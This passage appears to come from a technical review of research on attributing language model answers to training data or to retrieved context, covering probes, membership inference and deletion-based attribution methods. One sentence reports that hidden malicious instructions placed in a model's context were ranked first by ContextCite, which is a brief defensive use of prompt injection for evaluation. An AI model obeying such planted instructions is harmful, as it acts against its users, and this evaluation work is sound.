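A value of 1 means the model has kept the whole improvement, and 0 means it has lost all of it. The term $\ell_{\text{before}}$ comes from the model just before it first sees the passage, so it serves as the baseline without the resource. Even an invented fact needs this baseline, because ordinary English makes some of its words easy to predict, such as "leadership" after "Zorgon's". Subtracting the earlier value removes that part of the score.

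The probability rose immediately after each exposure, then declined until the next one. The increase was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for sentences that combined several of its facts. Identical repetitions produced larger increases than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the two were at a similar level. The seven-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the one-billion-parameter model. Versions already trained on more text gained no more than earlier ones.

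Unlike studies that count words in existing text, this experiment controlled when the model saw each fact, so the increases in log probability must come from the passages. But the model can still fail to give the correct answer after its log probability rises. If a phrase's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the model has learned something but will still almost never produce the phrase.

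*Physics of Language Models* (2023) goes further in preventing guesses by using biographies of 100,000 invented people, most of whose attributes are independent random draws. A birth date has 67,200 possible values (200 × 12 × 28), and most other attributes have between 100 and 1,000. A model can't infer where a person was born even from a Swedish-sounding name. The one exception is the city where a person works, which a model can infer from the employer.

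This control makes the data less realistic, because real names do carry information. *FictionalQA* (2025) presents invented facts in the styles of ordinary web pages instead of fixed templates, to recover some realism. With either kind of data, a researcher could put one fact only in the training text, another only in an attached graph and a third in both, then compare the answers.

### Keeping facts out of the weights

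A further approach starts with real facts and tries to prevent the model from memorizing them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained small models on Wikipedia text with database lookups written into it. Later papers call these limited memory language models. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, a query for his birth date and the database's reply come just before the date itself. The training loss omits the reply:

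$$L=-\sum_{t\notin V}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *V* contains the positions of the returned values and the marker that closes each lookup. Training never rewards the model for predicting Napoleon's birth date from memory. The model learns to write the query and to copy the date once the database returns it. A separate model identified the facts to handle this way and filled the database with 54.6 million triples.

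The table gives results on LAMA's T-REx questions that end with the blank. An answer counts as correct if the right word is among the first five words the model writes, so the scores are not comparable with P@1. The ordinary models were trained on the same text without lookups.

| Design and size | Ordinary model | With database | Database switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 41.2 | 54.6 | 32.0 |
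| LLaMA 2, 176 million | 46.3 | 54.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 44.9 | 58.7 | 36.4 |
| LLaMA 2, 382 million | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |

Without its database, every model does much worse than with it, and also worse than its ordinary counterpart, so the training moved some knowledge out of the weights. But the models still keep 59 to 66 percent of their full scores. For the largest model, the share of answers that depend on the database could be anywhere from 19.6 to 58.1 percent.

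In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve factual answers and don't memorize them, but these scores don't support a claim that strong. In the main text, they acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the models. The annotating model may have missed some facts, which the training loss would still include. Some of the remaining score probably comes from guessing, because the test includes sentences such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian ____", where "actor" is a reasonable guess.

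Facts in open-ended biographies are harder to guess. A reference source supported 31.9 percent of the largest model's statements when it used the database and 12.8 percent when it did not, compared with 14.0 percent for the ordinary model. The share of the score that remains without the database is smaller here than on T-REx. Switching off the database may disrupt a model that has learned to rely on it, in which case the weights hold more facts than these results indicate.

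Deleting an entry is a more direct test. Zhao and colleagues used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to look up the facts. They then deleted the database entries for 5 percent of the set. A statistical test could no longer distinguish the model from one never trained on the deleted facts, while its performance on everything else was unchanged.

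This is a good result for a correction made only in the database. However, the authors in TOFU are invented, so Llama could not have read about them before. If someone deleted Dante's birthplace from the database, the same model might still answer "Florence" from its original training.

*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) describes a way to find facts that a model can still produce after their database entries are deleted. The model answers each question with the full database, then with the relevant entry deleted, and finally with retrieval switched off as well.

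| Correct after deletion, retrieval on | Correct with retrieval off | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The weights can still supply the answer |
| Yes | No | Another database entry helped |
| No | Yes | The weights can supply it, but retrieval interfered |
| No | No | Neither source supplied the answer |

For example, if someone deleted the entry stating that Geri Halliwell is famous for the Spice Girls, an entry listing the group's members could still lead the model to the answer. Without the run with retrieval off, that answer would seem to come from the model's weights. The audit counts any correct answer in that run as parametric leakage, even a lucky guess, so the measure works best for facts that are hard to guess.

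A newer design, *Co-LMLM* (2026), replaces the database of triples with an index of free-form factual phrases, which could cover facts that don't fit neatly into a subject, relation and object.

### From invented facts to familiar ones

A clear result on facts that only one source contains may not hold for facts that both contain. In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues asked models to get from one page to another by following links, with or without the text of each page. The real and invented worlds had the same links.

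The page text raised GPT-5-mini's success rate only from 50.8 to 52.3 percent in the real world, but from 19.8 to 30.6 percent in the invented one. All six models gained more in the invented world (9.2 to 14.2 points) than in the real one (1.5 to 5.7 points). A test that used only invented names would therefore overstate how much the same text helps with familiar subjects. GPT-5-mini evidently drew on other knowledge in the real world. Even with the page text, 35 percent of its steps mentioned people or places that it had not yet seen on any page.

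The invented version of this task also leaks more information than the questions did. A model can make some progress from the names alone, because a link to the University of Metrovale suggests a route to Metrovale.

Facts planted in the weights can also be unrepresentative of the facts a model learned in its original training. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on obscure biomedical and academic facts. Before fine-tuning, the models could answer at most 6 percent of a sample of the questions, and for their detailed analysis the researchers also removed facts that a model already knew. After fine-tuning, the models recalled at least 97 percent of the facts but answered only 5 to 18 percent of the questions that required chaining two of them. A model that fails to use a planted fact in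 such a question may still be able to use one from its original training.

Some evidence supports using invented data. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) cites earlier work showing that small models trained on invented biographies store and use facts in much the same way as large language models. But models that store facts similarly may still differ in when they rely on their weights and when they rely on a document. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) argues that informative context during training shifts a model from learning facts in its weights towards relying on the context. A small model trained on short invented biographies might therefore use an attached document less than a model trained on long texts, even if both had seen the same facts equally often.

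## Reading the source from the model's internal state

Even when a model would give the same answer from a graph as from its weights, the vectors it computes to reach that answer might differ. Several teams have tried to identify the answer's source from these vectors, which make up the model's internal state.

### Which triples left a trace in training

ERNIE and K-Adapter take in information from a knowledge graph during training, so one way to study them is to compare each with its base model. Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022) did this in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, using a method they call the Graph Convolution Simulator.

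They begin by defining knowledge as a statistical relationship. Each entity has a vector, which the model computes from the entity's name, and a neighbourhood, which consists of the entities it is linked to in the graph. A model knows the graph to the extent that its vectors carry information about the neighbourhoods. The measure is mutual information,

$$I(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{g})=D\big(P(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{g})\,\|\,P(\mathbf{x})\,P(\mathbf{g})\big)$$

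where **x** is an entity's vector, **g** its neighbourhood and *D* the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the vectors and the neighbourhoods are unrelated. If the graph training worked, the enhanced model's vectors should have more mutual information with the graph than the base model's.

This gives one number for the whole graph. To find out which triples account for the change, Hou and colleagues train a small network to turn the base vectors into the enhanced ones, and let information flow only along the graph's links. Its central part is a graph-attention layer, which mixes each entity's vector with those of its neighbours. In simplified form,

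$$\mathbf{z}_i=\sum_{j}a_{ij}\,\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/t)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ik}/t)}$$

where the sums cover entity *i* and its neighbours, *s* is a learned score for how useful one entity's vector is to another, and *t* is a constant set to 0.1. The attention weights *a* for each entity add up to 1. Suppose the best way to turn RoBERTa's vector for Dante into K-Adapter's is to mix in a good deal of the vector for Florence. The link between the two then gets a large attention weight. Hou and colleagues count a triple as integrated if its weight is above 0.1.

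By this measure, they report, fewer than 30 percent of the triples entered either model (28.9 percent for K-Adapter). Less than 0.01 percent of the triples giving dates of birth or death did. The number of training sentences for a triple was almost uncorrelated with its weight (−0.0055).

### How far the 30 percent depends on the cut-off

Hou and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.1 heuristically and note that others may prefer a different one. Adam Smith's birthplace, Kirkcaldy, passed with a weight of 0.108 and the location of the Mauna Kea Observatory in Hawaii failed with 0.060, so a small change in the cut-off would reverse either result.

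A bigger problem is that the weights add up to 1, so at most nine of an entity's triples can exceed 0.1. An entity with 50 triples can therefore have at most 18 percent of them count as integrated. If an entity has only one triple, that triple counts as integrated unless at least 0.9 of the weight stays on the entity itself. K-Adapter's results are consistent with this. Among pairs of entities linked only to each other, 58.9 percent of triples counted as integrated and 41.1 percent of entities retained more than 0.9 of the weight, which adds up to 100 percent. Among well-connected entities, only 24.0 percent of triples counted as integrated. Hou and colleagues infer that K-Adapter absorbs simple relations more easily, but the limit on the weights would also tend to lower the percentage for well-connected entities.

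The constant *t* adds to the effect. Dividing the scores by 0.1 multiplies the differences between them by ten, so a neighbour that scores 0.5 higher than another gets about 150 times its weight. This tends to concentrate the weight on one or two neighbours. K-Adapter's graph has about 3.3 triples per entity, counting each triple for both of its entities, and on average just under one of those passed. The share of around 30 percent may therefore reflect the attention layer as much as K-Adapter.

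For ERNIE, the detailed figures count entities instead of triples. 61.7 percent of entities qualify as integrated, while the other 38.3 percent had more than 0.9 of the weight on themselves. This standard for integration is much looser than the one for triples, so the two models' figures aren't comparable.

The method measures change, so the weight on a neighbour's vector may also be low because RoBERTa already encoded the fact. This could partly explain why only 0.12 percent of triples about countries passed, since they often involve well-known entities. The method also ignores relation labels, so it can't distinguish being born in Florence from dying there.

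To check the method, Hou and colleagues retrained both models with only the integrated part of the graph. This left K-Adapter with a tenth of its training sentences and ERNIE with 62 percent of its entity vectors. The table gives F1 scores on two entity-typing tests.

| Model | Open Entity, everything | Open Entity, integrated only | FIGER, everything | FIGER, integrated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
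| ERNIE | 73.19 | 74.62 | 71.13 | 70.60 |
| K-Adapter | 75.94 | 75.95 | 76.69 | 76.59 |

The scores hardly changed, but this is weak support. ERNIE's score on Open Entity also held up when Cao and colleagues falsified most of its vectors, so the task barely depends on which facts a model receives. The reverse experiment is more convincing, because the models did worse on FIGER when Hou and colleagues removed the integrated part than when they removed the non-integrated part, even though removing the integrated part left K-Adapter with about nine times as many sentences to learn from. The attention weights therefore seem to identify material that matters for training.

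They still don't show where an answer comes from. Dante's vector may have moved towards Florence's without the model using that change when asked where he was born.

### Probes trained on conflicts

When the knowledge is in the prompt, researchers can examine each answer separately, usually with a linear probe. The model processes a prompt, and the researchers save the vector **h** that it computes at a chosen layer and word. They do this for many prompts whose answers they have labelled by source, then fit a simple classifier:

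$$p=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)$$

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the answer came from the model's weights. The probe learns only **w** and *b*, and the language model doesn't change. If the probe is also accurate on new prompts, the vectors contain information correlated with the label.

The hard part is labelling each answer with its source. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) did this by creating conflicts between the prompt and the model's learned knowledge. They asked each model a question, then asked it again after a false statement, choosing a false answer to which the model assigned a very low probability. When told that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had its headquarters in Lyon, Llama 3 8B repeated "Lyon", which counts as an answer from the context. When told that Toyota owned OneDrive,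 Mistral 7B answered "Microsoft", which counts as parametric, or drawn from learned knowledge. They discarded answers that matched neither source, and questions in which the subject's name resembled the answer.

They sorted the relations into eight groups, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the remaining one, so it couldn't succeed by learning which relations favour which source. The best accuracy was 87 percent, for Pythia-1.4B, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probe achieved this by reading a middle layer at the words of the question that express the relation. Accuracy varied with the random choice of training examples, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points in some cases.

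The probe may be detecting how familiar the subject is to the model. Tighidet and colleagues found that models gave the parametric answer more often for subjects that occur frequently in the Pile. If 80 percent of parametric answers concerned famous subjects and 80 percent of context answers concerned obscure ones, a probe that detected only fame would be right 80 percent of the time. As a control, the researchers also trained probes on the first token of the prompt, which comes before the false information, and these did no better than chance. But the first token of "The Wii U system software" is "The", which carries no information about how familiar the subject is, so the control doesn't rule out familiarity for subjects with longer names.

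Conflicts also make the two kinds of answer easy to distinguish. Unlike a parametric answer, a context answer repeats a word from the prompt, so a probe may only need to detect that the model is about to repeat something. When the document and the weights agree, the answer is a repetition whichever source the model used. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this case and shows only a correlation.

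### Labels without conflicts

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built their training data, AttriWiki, from facts that only one source can supply. They took names from Wikipedia passages and asked the model for each name in three ways, without showing it the passage. If the model succeeded even once, they treated the name as known and removed it from the passage, so a correct completion had to come from the weights. If it failed every time, they left the name in the passage and removed a different one, so that a gap in the text wouldn't reveal which source the answer came from. Each passage ended with a cue such as "The [description] is called". This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models.

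Their main probe combines the vectors from all layers, with a learned weight for each. The table gives its F1 scores, averaged over the two sources with equal weight. "Words alone" is the better of two classifiers that use only the text. The last two columns compare Tighidet and colleagues' type of probe with the AttriWiki probe on conflict prompts.

| Model | Words alone | Probe at the start of the answer | Probe at the end of the name | Conflicts, Tighidet's probe | Conflicts, AttriWiki probe |
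|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

A slightly more complex probe also scored 0.96 at best. Across models and methods, classifiers that used words alone scored about 0.65 to 0.67. So the two groups of passages differ in wording, and passages with known names contain more general terms such as "countries" and "nationalities". This difference explains some of the probe's success but far from all of it.

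The words-alone score can't rule out that the probe detects some other difference inside the model between the groups. In AttriWiki, the passage contains the answer in every context example and in no parametric one. A probe could therefore do very well by detecting whether the passage contains an answer, without detecting whether the model uses it.

Brink and colleagues tested for such shortcuts with questions from SQuAD:

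- They paired questions that the model could answer unaided with random passages. The probe labelled 92 percent of the answers parametric, so it doesn't just detect that a passage is present.
- They used passages that contained the correct answer in an unrelated context, as a decoy. The linear probe fell to 0.724 and the more complex one to 0.541, close to chance. The complex probe had evidently learned to look for repeated words, and the linear probe may depend on them in part.
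- They gave the model the original passage for questions it could also answer unaided, so that both sources were sufficient. The probe labelled 87.1 percent of these answers as coming from the context.

Nobody knows the true source of these answers, so the 87.1 percent reflects only the probe's classifications, which can't be checked. Brink and colleagues nevertheless conclude from it that the models "overwhelmingly default to the contextual channel". The figure does show that the probe detects more than whether the model has stored a fact, since the model had stored all of these facts. But a probe that only detected whether the passage answers the question would also label most of these answers as context and most answers given with random passages as parametric.

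The conflict prompts are a better test of that explanation. In every one, the context offers an answer and the model can also produce its own, so both sources are always available. A probe that detected only availability would score close to chance, but the AttriWiki probe scores 0.77 to 0.81 without any training on conflict prompts. It must be detecting something related to which source the model uses, although familiar subjects and repeated words could contribute to these scores too.

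The probe's labels are also linked to errors. When a question required the model's own knowledge but the probe indicated that it had relied on an irrelevant passage, errors were up to 70 percent more frequent. When the model had no stored answer and needed the passage, but the probe indicated that it had relied on its own knowledge, errors were about 30 percent more frequent. This suggests that the labels reflect the source the model used, but a confused model might also produce both a wrong answer and an unusual internal state.

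*Cited but Unused* (2026) casts more doubt on measurements made while the passage is present. In tests on six models, signals of this kind separated memorised claims from claims taken from the passage no better than chance on five models, and worse than chance on the sixth. The paper's explanation is that a supporting passage in the prompt makes the model confident about both kinds of claim. AttriWiki avoids this problem by removing the name from the passage whenever the model knows it, so its high scores come from an easier situation than the one where a user would most need the probe.

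According to *Cited but Unused*, the useful information is what the model would have answered before it received the passage and how much the passage changes that answer. Even this is only a rough guide, because without the passage the models still produced 33 to 84 percent of the memorised claims, depending on the model, and 10 to 60 percent of the others.

### Comparing runs with and without the passage

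Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, make such a comparison inside the network. They call their method Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM), after a theory of how people distinguish things they perceived from things they imagined. The model processes each prompt twice, with and without a passage. At each selected layer *ℓ*, the researchers take the vector at the last token from both runs, subtract one from the other, and measure how far the difference extends in a fixed direction **v**:

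$$m_\ell=\big(\mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{with}}-\mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{without}}\big)\cdot\mathbf{v}_\ell$$

The direction is the one along which these differences vary most in a sample of 100 passages. This gives about 10 to 20 numbers per passage. A simple classifier then uses these numbers, along with a few measures of how the passage changes the output, to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data. The idea is that a passage the model was trained on should change the model's internal state differently from a new one.

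The score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen training passage above a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 0.5. On WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages, CRM scored between 0.71 and 0.95 across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Standard methods that use only the probability the model assigns to the text scored at most 0.60. On BookMIA, a similar set of book extracts, CRM scored between 0.84 and 0.97 on three models. On a third set, MIMIR, it scored between 0.49 and 0.55, close to guessing.

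Even a perfect score would not identify the source of an answer. A model might read the answer from the prompt even if it has trained on the passage, or know the fact from another text if it hasn't. Yu and colleagues state that training on the passage makes recall possible, and that CRM "does not certify source use for individual generations".

### Exposure in training, or the date of the text?

It isn't even clear that CRM detects training exposure. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the original WikiMIA uses articles created before 2017 as training passages and pages about events from 2023 onwards as new ones. *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) gives two examples, a passage about a military offensive in the Congo in 2014 and one about the Academy Awards of March 2023. The difference between CRM's two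 runs includes everything the passage adds, so it may reflect the passage's period and subject rather than training exposure.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that training passages can often be distinguished from new ones by their text alone. They trained a classifier on word counts, without using a language model. On WikiMIA it identified 94.7 percent of the training passages while mislabelling 5 percent of the new ones. Checking only whether the latest date in a passage fell before 2023 identified 52.3 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for the best published method that used a model. BookMIA has a similar flaw, because its new passages come from books first published in 2023 or later. The word-count classifier reached an AUC of 0.91 on it, about as good as CRM.

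Yu and colleagues did control for topic. They replaced the new passages with ones that more closely resembled the training passages, and CRM's AUC changed by at most 0.06 on the three models they tested. The check was worthwhile because the AUC of a simpler measure, the size of the change between the two runs, dropped from 0.93 to 0.58 on Mistral 7B. But the matched passages still differ from the training passages in date. In another control, they shuffled the labels, and the AUC fell to 0.5. This rules out a classifier that merely memorised its examples, but not one that relies on dates, since shuffling also breaks the link between label and date.

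The labels may also be wrong for these models. WikiMIA assumes a model trained before 2023, and *MIA-Tuner* (2024) already called it "somewhat outdated". Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024 and may well have trained on pages about the events of early 2023. Yu and colleagues say the new passages start even earlier, in February 2018, which would make this more likely. If a model has trained on both groups of passages, CRM can't be separating them by whether the model has seen them.

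MIMIR looks like the natural way to settle the question. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), who built it, report in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that both of its groups come from the same part of the Pile, such as its Wikipedia pages, one from the training portion and the other from the portion held back for testing. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) likewise notes that the documents were in random order before the split. Yu and colleagues instead attribute the failure on MIMIR to the groups coming from different collections, with training passages from the Pile and new ones from Wikipedia and patents. Even if they did, that difference should have made the groups easier to tell apart.

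So CRM succeeds only where the groups differ in date, as we would expect if it detects the date. But its failure on MIMIR is not conclusive, because MIMIR's labels hold for models trained on the Pile, such as Pythia, and Yu and colleagues used Llama, Mistral and Qwen. All of MIMIR's Wikipedia pages date from 2020 or earlier, so these newer models have probably trained on both groups, in which case even a perfect detector of exposure would score 0.5. Running CRM on Pythia would be a fairer test.

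It would also be hard to detect whether a text was in the training data. Duan and colleagues tried five standard detection methods on Pythia, and almost all scored below 0.6 except on computer code. One reason is that new text usually overlaps with the training data. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in MIMIR's new Wikipedia passages also occur in the training data. The overlap matters even more for factual questions, because a model can learn Dante's birthplace from any of thousands of pages.

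Testing CRM on older and newer pages that the model never trained on could separate the effect of date from that of exposure. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) ran this kind of test on existing detection methods, comparing held-back Wikipedia pages with pages written after 2023. The methods still classed the older pages as training data. If CRM did the same, its signal on WikiMIA would have to come at least partly from the date.

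### Why a readable signal is not proof of use

Even a probe that always identified the right source would show only that the network's vectors contain information about the source. The network may not use that information to produce its answer. A vector of thousands of numbers holds a great deal of information about the prompt, and training a probe means searching the vector for anything that correlates with the label.

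*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes two safeguards from research on grammar. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on shuffled labels as well as real ones. If a probe does almost as well on the shuffled labels, it is memorising examples and its score is little evidence about the model. This check would miss a probe that relies on fame or date, because both correlate with the true labels. In 2021, Elazar and others removed the information being probed for, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's vectors. If the model's own predictions stay the same afterwards, it wasn't using that information.

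Yu and colleagues also added random noise to groups of layers in the network. Noise in layers 4 to 8 of one Qwen model lowered the AUC of their classifier, CRM, by about 0.4. This shows that the classifier depends on information passing through those layers. They regard the result as causal evidence, but it does not show whether the model's answers also depend on that information.

Tighidet and colleagues describe an experiment in which Qinan Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) found the parts of the attention mechanism that contributed most to parametric and context answers, then strengthened or weakened them. This changed which source the model used, an effect on the answer itself that no probe result can show. However, the questions were all about capital cities and always involved a conflict between the two sources.

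When the passage and the model's weights support the same answer, that answer may not have a single source. Brink and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhao and others, who traced the two kinds of knowledge through largely separate parts of the attention mechanism and found both signals present at once. If the passage and the weights each raise the probability of "Florence", and either would have been enough alone, a label that can name only one source leaves the other out of the explanation.

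The AttriWiki probe assigned 87.1 percent of answers to the context, but removing the passage is a poor way to check this. By design, the model could answer all of these questions without the passage, so its answers would generally stay the same even if the probe is right. A better check would be to replace the answer in each passage with a false one and measure how often the model follows it. If the probe is right, this follow rate should be much higher for the answers it assigned to the context than for the remaining 12.9 percent. Like any follow rate, it would cover only cases of conflict, but it would check the probe's classifications against the model's behavior.

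## Removing passages, and asking the model for its source

Researchers can trace an answer more directly than by training a probe. They can delete parts of the context and see whether the answer becomes less probable, or they can ask the model where the answer came from.

### Scoring passages by deleting them

Leave-one-out attribution removes one passage at a time. If *C* is the full set of passages, *c* is one of them and *Y* is the model's answer to question *X*, the passage's score is

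$$s(c)=\log P(Y\mid C,X)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus c,X)$$

A high score means the answer becomes much less probable without the passage. Computing the scores takes one run per passage, so *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates them with less computation, for instance by first using a smaller model to discard unpromising passages.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random combinations of sentences instead. Each sentence has an even chance of being left out of a run, and each run gives a new probability *p* for the original answer. They then fit a linear model to the results:

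$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+w_1v_1+w_2v_2+\dots+w_dv_d$$

Here *v* is 1 if a run kept the sentence and 0 if it didn't, and the weight *w* is the sentence's score. The fitting method, Lasso, sets most weights to zero. This works well because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. In another example, Llama 3 70B named Steven Wilson as an artist who had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. Text about the album scored highest (7.96), followed by text about his work with the band (5.17).

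Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95 percent of the time. But the model could only have gotten these instructions from the context, whereas it can often recall a fact from its weights.

Shapley values, from game theory, are suited to passages that overlap. A passage's Shapley value is how much adding it to the prompt raises the answer's log probability, averaged over every order in which the passages could be added one at a time. The number of combinations doubles with each added passage, so, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes, the exact calculation is feasible only for a few documents.

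The table below uses invented probabilities for a question about a poet's birthplace.

| Poet | Passages stating the birthplace | Probability with all passages | Without one of them | Without any | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | One | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Obscure | Two | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.95 |
| Dante | One | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

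In the second row, either passage can replace the other, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, while the Shapley value divides the credit between them. In the third row, the passage states that Dante was born in Florence, but the model's weights also encode this fact. Shapley values can't correct for this, because every order of adding passages starts with the trained model.

The score of 0.02 could mean that the model didn't use the passage, or that it copied "Florence" from the passage but could have given the same answer without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ContextCite can give low scores to sources that support an answer the model could give without them, and that it may fail when several sources repeat a fact.

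*Cited but Unused* shows that a low score can be misleading. The study replaced a date or other number throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, the study counted the claim as parametric. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original value without any passage for 220 claims, yet it followed the altered passage on 191 of them. For those 191 claims, the model could have given the same answer with the passages deleted, even though altering them changed its answer.

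The study also tested how well deletion scores separate parametric claims from claims that followed the passages. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Leave-one-out reached only 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite reached 0.51 on Qwen2.5 7B.

### Passages of known origin

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, controlled what the models had learned by fine-tuning three of them on one text collection from the WMDP benchmark and leaving out a second. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions from WMDP, they retrieved three relevant passages from each collection, shuffled them, and had GPT-4o join them into one document with every passage's origin marked. They call the result WMDP-Cyber++.

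The fine-tuning added knowledge. Accuracy without any passages rose from 42.2 to 76.6 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8 to 96.8 percent for Qwen3 8B.

Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM combines deletion with a test of each passage on its own, and TokenShapley compares vectors inside the model instead of output probabilities. None of the four labels a passage's source, so the researchers added a rule that, roughly, treats a passage with a large share of the total score as new information and one with a small share as information already in the weights. They applied this rule to questions that a model could answer without passages after fine-tuning but not before. The best method labelled 52 percent of passages correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

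This result was hard to avoid because the fine-tuned model can answer all of these questions without a passage. Deleting an unfamiliar passage should therefore matter about as little as deleting a familiar one. The unfamiliar passage may word the answer differently, but the answer is already stored in the model's weights. The labels also record whether a passage was in the fine-tuning text, not which source the model used.

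The paper says the questions and their correct answers also came from the training data. If the models trained on them directly, they could have learned an answer without learning what the passages say.

The other measures in the study look at whether each method finds the passages that matter. They compare the accuracy *A* of the original model with no passages, with all of them, with only the highest-scoring ones, and with those removed:

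$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{A_{\text{top only}}-A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{none}}}\qquad\quad \text{necessity}=\frac{A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{top removed}}}{A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{none}}}$$

For Qwen3 32B, the passage that TokenShapley ranked first had a sufficiency of 0.62 and a necessity of 0.05. On its own, it provided almost two thirds of the benefit of all six passages, but removing it made little difference because the other five could replace it. TracLLM's top three passages had a sufficiency of 1.00 and a necessity of 0.44. Trinh and colleagues combine the two measures as a geometric mean, so a method has to do well on both to get a high combined score.

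They also compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, giving more weight to the top of the list. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of this agreement and the geometric mean.

### Effect on the answer, or support for it?

Trinh and colleagues regard the low agreement as a fault because they think a passage that contributes to an answer should keep its score after the model has learned what the passage says. Whether they are right depends on what "contribute" means. Worledge and others had earlier distinguished contributive attribution, which looks for the sources that caused an answer, from corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support it. Deleting a passage has less effect once the model knows its contents, so a method that measures effect should change the passage's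 score. Trinh and colleagues say they adopt the contributive definition, but their test of agreement favors scores that reflect whether a passage supports the answer.

They want this for a practical reason. Suppose a passage contains the correct statement that the command df.append() works in version 1.x of pandas, a data-analysis library. If the model can already give this information without the passage, the passage gets a low score, and a system that drops low-scoring passages would discard the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

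That is a good reason to measure support, but it is better to do so separately. *MaxShapley* (2025) has a language model split an answer into key points, rates how well each source supports each point, and computes Shapley values from those ratings. With no sources, the total is zero by definition, so knowledge in the weights can't lower a source's score.

If someone wants to know whether correcting a passage would correct the model's answer, the passage's effect on the answer matters more than whether the passage supports it. Altering the passage measures that effect better than deleting it.

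### Asking the model

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how a model produces its reply when asked for the source of an answer. They used 155 facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and five other relations, and tested two OLMo and two Qwen3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Before each question, the model received a one-sentence document. For a question about the capital of France, the document could give the capital as Paris, give it as Tokyo, name the capital of Canada, or mention melting snow. The model was instructed to use a relevant document even if it contradicted the model's own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from that knowledge.

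After answering, the model had to name the source of its answer as "context" or "knowledge". The expected reply was "context" for the documents about France and "knowledge" for the other two. A model could arrive at this reply by checking the document again, comparing the answer with its stored knowledge, or using information left over from producing the answer.

Afendulev and colleagues separated these possibilities by editing the key-value cache after the model had answered and before they asked about the source. When a model processes a token, each layer stores two vectors for it. The key helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to it, and the value is the information they then receive. Both depend on the preceding text, so the same question leaves different vectors after a document about Paris than after one about snow. For each fact, all the documents had the same number of tokens,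 so vectors copied from one run would fit the same positions in another. The results below held for all four models.

| Edit to the cache | Reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Delete the document that says Tokyo | 0% |
| Replace it with the document about Canada | 0% |
| Replace the document about Canada with the one that says Paris | 0% |
| Replace the question and answer with those from a run that reported the other source | 100% |
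| Replace the question and answer with those from a run of the same kind | 0% |

After a replacement, the models could quote the new document but did not base their report on it. In the fourth row, the two runs had the same question and the same answer, "Paris", and the researchers did not change the document. Checking the answer against known facts would therefore have given the same report before and after. The report must depend on information stored while the model processed and answered the question.

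Tests with Wikipedia paragraphs gave nearly the same result, with transplants changing 97.2 to 100 percent of reports. Transplanting the question's vectors without the answer's was less reliable, changing almost every report in some comparisons but only 6.7 percent in one with the larger OLMo model.

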